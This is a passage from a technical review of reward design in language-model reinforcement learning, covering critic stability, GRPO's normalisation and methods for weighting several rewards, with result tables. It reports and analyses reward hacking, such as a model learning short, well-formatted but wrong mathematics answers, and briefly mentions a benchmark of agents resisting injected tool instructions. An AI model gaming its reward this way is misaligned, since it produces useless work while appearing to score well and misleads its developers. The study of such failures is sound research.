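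Levelling off, together with two other changes to how the critic learns, kept training stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks. The best scores were higher than ordinary PPO's by a relative 14.9% on coding, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on search. Each method was run once on each task.

A bounded reward doesn't guarantee a stable critic. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), PPO's training reward collapsed on mathematics problems even though every reward was 0 or 1. Changing PPO's limit on each update fixed that run. In a harder setting that relied more on the critic, training became unstable again, and the critic predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1. Restricting its predictions to that range steadied the training.

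Neither study used a learned preference reward. Their results show that developers can stabilise a critic without reshaping the reward, but not that doing so would stop reward hacking. A better critic might even speed up reward hacking by helping to optimise the policy for a faulty reward more efficiently.

### Comparing best checkpoints

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. A better goal should raise that peak, so this is the strongest evidence in their study against the view that levelling off improves the goal. PAR mainly prolongs the period in which the policy is good. This is useful because the training reward levels off during that period, so the developer can judge when to stop without an outside judge. Direct preference optimization, which has no reward to reshape, also did well on the same dialogue data and beat PAR in several comparisons.

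Wang and colleagues' results at equal KL divergence suggest that levelling off improves the goal itself, but they used PPO throughout and didn't test a steadier critic. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could train one model on the raw reward and another on a levelled-off reward in each of three settings.

| Setting | If levelling off improves the goal | If it only steadies the critic |
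|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary critic | Levelled-off reward does better | Levelled-off reward does better |
| PPO with a steadied critic | Levelled-off reward does better | No difference |
| No critic and no division by the spread | Levelled-off reward does better | No difference |

The steadied critic could use the weighting from Zhou and colleagues' EasyPPO, and the last row could use Dr. GRPO. The developer should train each combination with a range of KL weights and several random seeds, saving checkpoints throughout. The developer would compare policies at equal KL divergence, then select the best checkpoint from each combination on one set of prompts and compare those checkpoints on another. The judges should be people, or at least models not trained on the same comparisons. About 3,500 judgements per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 70% to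 73%.

One more run would isolate the effect of reward size. Dividing both the raw reward and $\beta$ by 20 leaves the ideal policy unchanged but gives the critic much smaller numbers to predict. If that run matches PAR, the curve is unnecessary. If its policy still hacks the reward while PAR's doesn't, the critic's difficulty with large numbers can't explain the difference.

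## Do the weights decide which rewards a model learns?

The convexity defence of weighted sums shows that suitable weights exist, and OpenAI treated the weights of its reward signals as an influence on a model's behaviour when it explained the GPT-4o update. But the training algorithm converts the weighted total into advantages before it updates the policy, and in GRPO that conversion can weaken or cancel a weight's effect.

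### What GRPO does to a reward

Suppose GRPO draws $G$ responses to a prompt and their training rewards are $u_1, \dots, u_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \mathrm{mean}(u_1, \dots, u_G)}{\mathrm{std}(u_1, \dots, u_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

Subtracting the mean cancels the offset $C(x)$, and dividing by the spread cancels any rescaling. Straight-line transformations therefore have no effect on GRPO's advantages, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. But dividing by the spread also removes information about the size of the gaps between scores. A group whose scores run from 0.50 to 0.51 produces advantages as large as a group with the same pattern running from 0 to 10.

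In a group of two, the advantages depend only on which response scored higher, so any strictly increasing transformation, including PAR and LSC, trains the policy exactly as the raw reward does. In larger groups, the transformation has some effect, though less than in PPO.

Sources calculate the standard deviation differently. Vojnovic and Yun divide the sum of squared deviations by $G$ before taking the square root, which makes the advantages in a group of two +1 and −1. Dividing by $G-1$ instead makes them +0.71 and −0.71. With 16 responses, dividing by $G-1$ shrinks the advantages by only about 3%. The figures below are calculated with $G$ unless they come from an example that uses $G-1$.

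GRPO doesn't end at the exponential reweighting of the standard objective, partly because of its penalty. DeepSeek designed the penalty as an estimate of the KL divergence, but Vojnovic and Yun show that its derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ is $1 - \pi_0/\pi$, whereas that of the KL divergence is $1 + \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. In effect, GRPO penalises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$.

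Let $A(y)$ be the average advantage of response $y$ in groups whose other members come from the trained policy. At the end point, $A(y) + \beta\,\pi_0/\pi$ must be the same for every response. Averaged over the policy, $A(y)$ is 0 and $\pi_0/\pi$ is 1, so the common value is $\beta$. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.04$, the default in a popular training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper, GRPO divides the base probability of a response with an average advantage of −1 by 26. With the ordinary KL penalty, the response's probability relative to that of a response with an average advantage of 0 would fall by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

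If a prompt has only two possible responses and the groups are large, dividing by the spread makes the solution independent of the size of the reward gap. The table gives the probability of the better response when $\beta = 1$ and the base policy produces each response half the time.

| Reward gap | Standard objective | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 85.4% |

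At $\beta = 0.04$, GRPO's ideal policy gives the better response at least 99.8% of the time, however small the gap in reward. With the same even base policy and a gap of 0.01, the standard objective's ideal policy would give it 56% of the time. Such a small gap means that people are almost evenly split, or that noise in the reward model happened to favor one response. Real prompts have many possible responses, so tiny gaps have this large an effect only when all the responses in the group score about the same. The analysis also ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty and no longer dividing by the standard deviation roughly recovers the standard objective.

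### Normalising before or after adding

Developers who use several rewards usually add them up and run GRPO on the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this loses information. In their example, GRPO samples two responses, and each of two rewards is either 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases, because in a group of two they depend only on which total is higher.

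Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. The table omits that last step and divides by $G-1$, the convention their figures imply.

| Totals | Rewards summed first (GRPO) | Each reward normalised first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
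| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Both methods favour the same response in every row, but GDPO makes a prompt count twice as much within the batch when one response is better on both tests.

With equal weights, GDPO does no better than GRPO when three responses each pass exactly one of two tests, contrary to another claim by Liu and colleagues. Suppose two responses have the right answer in the wrong format, and the third has the wrong answer in the right format. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's are zero too, because every response that passes one test fails the other. The normalised format scores are therefore the normalised correctness scores with their signs reversed, and the two cancel. As a result, neither method favours the correct answers over the wrong one in such a group.

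More importantly, GRPO normalises the total reward, so each reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, and a reward on a wide scale dominates. GDPO divides out each reward's spread, so the weights determine the rewards' relative influence within any group where every reward varies. This removes the effect of different units but, like any division by the standard deviation, it can enlarge trivial differences.

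Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must pick the right software function and fill in its arguments. They used two rewards, a score from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call and a score of 0 or 1 for the output format. The table gives results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill, averaged over five training runs.

| Qwen2.5 model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
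|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GRPO without the division distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, yet the model trained with it never learned the format, so that distinction can't alone explain GDPO's gains. GDPO also removes an imbalance between the rewards, since the correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's. A larger weight on format might have produced some of the same gains under plain GRPO.

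### Accuracy against length

In a second test, the two rewards conflicted. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was 0 or 1. The results below are for AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
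| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but both methods left every model less accurate than it was before training. On easier problem sets, accuracy usually rose or stayed about the same. During the 1.5B model's training, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO, whose score began to decline again after about 400 steps.

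A developer who cares more about accuracy than length would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upward. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

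GRPO's normalisation can make a weight irrelevant. The table gives the advantages in two groups of four responses.

| Group | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct but long, two wrong but short, one wrong and long | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| All wrong, two short and two long | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

Only the length reward varies in the second group. Its weight multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other, and even a weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. A model often gets every attempt at a hard problem wrong, and GRPO then trains it for brevity at full strength, whatever the weight.

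This probably explains only part of the result. Liu and colleagues used a sampling technique that, in its original form, discards questions where every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they don't cancel within the group, yet it was nearly as insensitive to them.

Another explanation is the weighted sum itself. Leaving normalisation aside, going over the limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the length weight. At a weight of 0.5, the extra reasoning has to raise that chance by more than 50 percentage points. The untrained 7B model, which usually went over the limit, was only about 2 points more accurate on AIME than the GDPO model, which almost never did. On most questions, then, every weight in the sweep was high enough to favour short answers. The weights did matter, but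 the useful range was lower than the developers had guessed.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a *conditioned* length reward, which gives 1 for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem with a short answer and a 30% chance with a long one. With separate rewards, the long answer earns more on average only if the length weight is below 0.2. With the conditioned reward and weight $w$, the short answer earns $0.1(1+w)$ on average and the long one earns 0.3, so the long answer earns more for any weight below 2. If the chances are 90% and 95%, the short answer earns more at all the weights in the sweep. The conditioned reward therefore relaxes the limit on the length weight mainly where length makes a large relative difference to the chance of a correct answer.

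With this change and a length weight of 1, the GDPO model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its answers went over the length limit. The GRPO model's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers went over. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect. The conditioned reward is a product of two rewards, so the gain came from changing the terms in the sum as well as their weights.

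The team also used the conditioned reward for programming problems. Programs from models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases than programs from models trained with GRPO. When the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods led to about the same share of test cases passed, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer errors and their responses exceeded the length limit less often.

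### When the total rises and accuracy falls

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics using GRPO and three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Equal weights failed more severely here, and the model learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

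Yuan and colleagues call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*, because each reward measured what it was supposed to and the damage came from adding them. The right behaviour would still have earned the highest total, since a correct answer that was also short and well formatted would have scored 3, but the model had difficulty learning to produce such answers.

Suppose seven of eight responses are wrong but short and correctly formatted, so each scores 2. The eighth finds the right answer but runs out of space before closing the required tags, so it scores 1. GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.38 and the only correct one −2.65. Training then makes correct answers rarer, so later groups have even fewer to learn from. GDPO gives the same advantages in this group, because the correct answer gains on one reward and loses equally on each of the other two. The convexity argument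 doesn't rule out this outcome, because it applies only if training finds the best policy for the weights.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recomputes the weights as training goes on. Each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three factors, which are large when the reward's average is below that of the others, when its scores vary a lot relative to their average, and when it has stopped improving. The first factor is

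$$S_i = \log\big(1 + e^{5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is a running average of reward $i$ and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages. If accuracy averages 0.10 and the other two rewards 0.95, this factor alone gives accuracy a weight of 2.61 and each of the others 0.20. The correct answer in the group of eight would then score 2.61 against 0.39, and training would reinforce it.

The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method. The version used here raises the weight of whichever reward has recently improved most.

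| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP raised accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7% but lowered the mean of the three criteria from 75.4 to 66.8, so it made the model worse if the criteria are weighted equally. Anyone using a mathematics model would still choose AMRP, because a wrong answer is useless however tidy it is. Equal weights therefore did not match what the developers wanted.

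Two other runs beat the run with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, so the policy it learned was inefficient in the sense defined earlier. AMRP's advantage over those two runs did involve a trade-off. Compared with DRBO, it scored 9.6 points higher on accuracy but about 25 points lower on format and 26 lower on length.

This was a weak test of fixed weights. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes both. A weight on accuracy larger than the other two combined would have scored the correct answer higher. Until someone tests such a weighting, it is hard to say how much of AMRP's gain depends on the weights changing during training.

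AMRP raised accuracy because accuracy was the hardest of the three rewards. If the lowest-scoring reward had been an obscure formatting rule, AMRP would have moved weight to that instead. It can start from the developer's priorities, but on its own it gives more weight to harder rewards, whether or not they matter more.

Changing the algorithm affected the outcome almost as much as changing the weights. With equal weights, accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, while format scores fell in the same order, at 94.4, 86.2 and 53.5. AMRP raised accuracy under GDPO and PPO as well, but only to 57.2% and 57.8%. On a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, AMRP gained 2.7 points of accuracy over equal weights under GRPO, with almost no loss elsewhere.

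### Correlation, saturation and stage

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward on a large scale dominates it. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which has no units, and leaves the numerator unchanged. All the advantages in a group therefore change by the same factor. This alters how much each prompt counts but not which responses training favours within a group, so training would still discourage the correct answer in the group of eight. CorrGRPO also gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. The numerator doubles in the second case, but so does the divisor, because two perfectly correlated rewards vary instead of one.

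The reported gains are still substantial. A 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. In another test, agents had to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. On a benchmark not covered in training, Qwen2.5-7B's combined score for usefulness and security was 42.0% before training, 31.4% after plain GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO. Some of these gains may have little to do with correlations. Dividing by correlations makes the advantages depend on the scale of the rewards again, and the coding rewards had small weights, so CorrGRPO's advantages were probably smaller than GRPO's and any KL penalty had more influence relative to them. Retuning GRPO's learning rate and KL penalty would help test whether this explains the gains.

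The stage-aware and saturation-aware methods resemble AMRP more closely. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch) to stop a reward that the model has nearly mastered from adding noise. In one of the paper's examples, such a reward varies by only 0.05 across four responses, but normalising it separately turns this into an advantage of 1.41. This is nearly as large as the 1.73 from a reward that still separates good responses from bad, and it reverses the order of two responses.

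*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the reward's average as a fraction of its possible range. For rewards of 0 or 1, this saturation-aware rule behaves much like the stage-aware rule. If 95% of responses are short enough and 40% are correct, the stage-aware rule gives correctness 5.3 times the weight of length, and the saturation-aware rule with $\gamma = 0.75$ gives it 6.4 times.

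A model can learn its rewards in a different order on different tasks. In mathematics, the model learned format and length first. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the format reward had risen much, so their method moved weight toward format. The method improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over the same algorithm with equal weights.

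Wang, Chen and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for correctness and brevity. They averaged accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Stage-aware weights | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 856 |

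Only the saturation-aware method scored higher than the untrained model, and its lead of 2.1 points is no larger than the standard deviation between its training runs. Both adaptive methods mainly improved length, cutting it by more than 60% without a clear loss of accuracy. In separate tests, the saturation-aware method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also broke the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never in more than 1.7% of responses.

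### Rewards learned from preferences

Most of these tests rewarded things a program can check, such as a correct answer, a response within a length limit or working code. Only two used a model's judgement of open-ended writing, which is closer to the preference rewards in RLHF.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from ArmoRM, a learned reward model that rates several properties separately. AMRP's average score was 79.5 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 81.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 78.9 and 81.0 for equal weights. The three scores mostly rose together, so there was little need to trade one off against another. ArmoRM also scored the final responses, so the test couldn't detect whether a policy had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors.

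He and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. A Gemini model scored the summaries out of 10 for quality and out of 10 for conciseness. Their weights raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 under GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 under GDPO. Here too, the same judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

These methods are difficult to apply to Bradley-Terry rewards for two reasons. The adaptive rules measure how much of a reward the model has already earned, which requires a meaningful zero or maximum, and a Bradley-Terry reward has neither. Its arbitrary offset would also affect its coefficient of variation and therefore its weight. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the offset and suggest other ways to set the scale for learned rewards.

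The second difficulty is that learned scores almost never tie. When every response in a group passes a rule-based check, they all get the same reward, so that reward contributes nothing to the advantages. A learned reward would still give those responses slightly different scores, and GDPO would scale the differences up to the same spread as large ones, even if they were only noise.

Applying PAR to each reward before combining them would help with the first difficulty, because its limits of 0 and 1 would give the adaptive rules a fixed scale. It would not help with the second, because dividing by the group's spread undoes much of the flattening. A developer could instead leave out that division, or add a minimum value to the divisor so that differences smaller than the reward model's typical error stay small.
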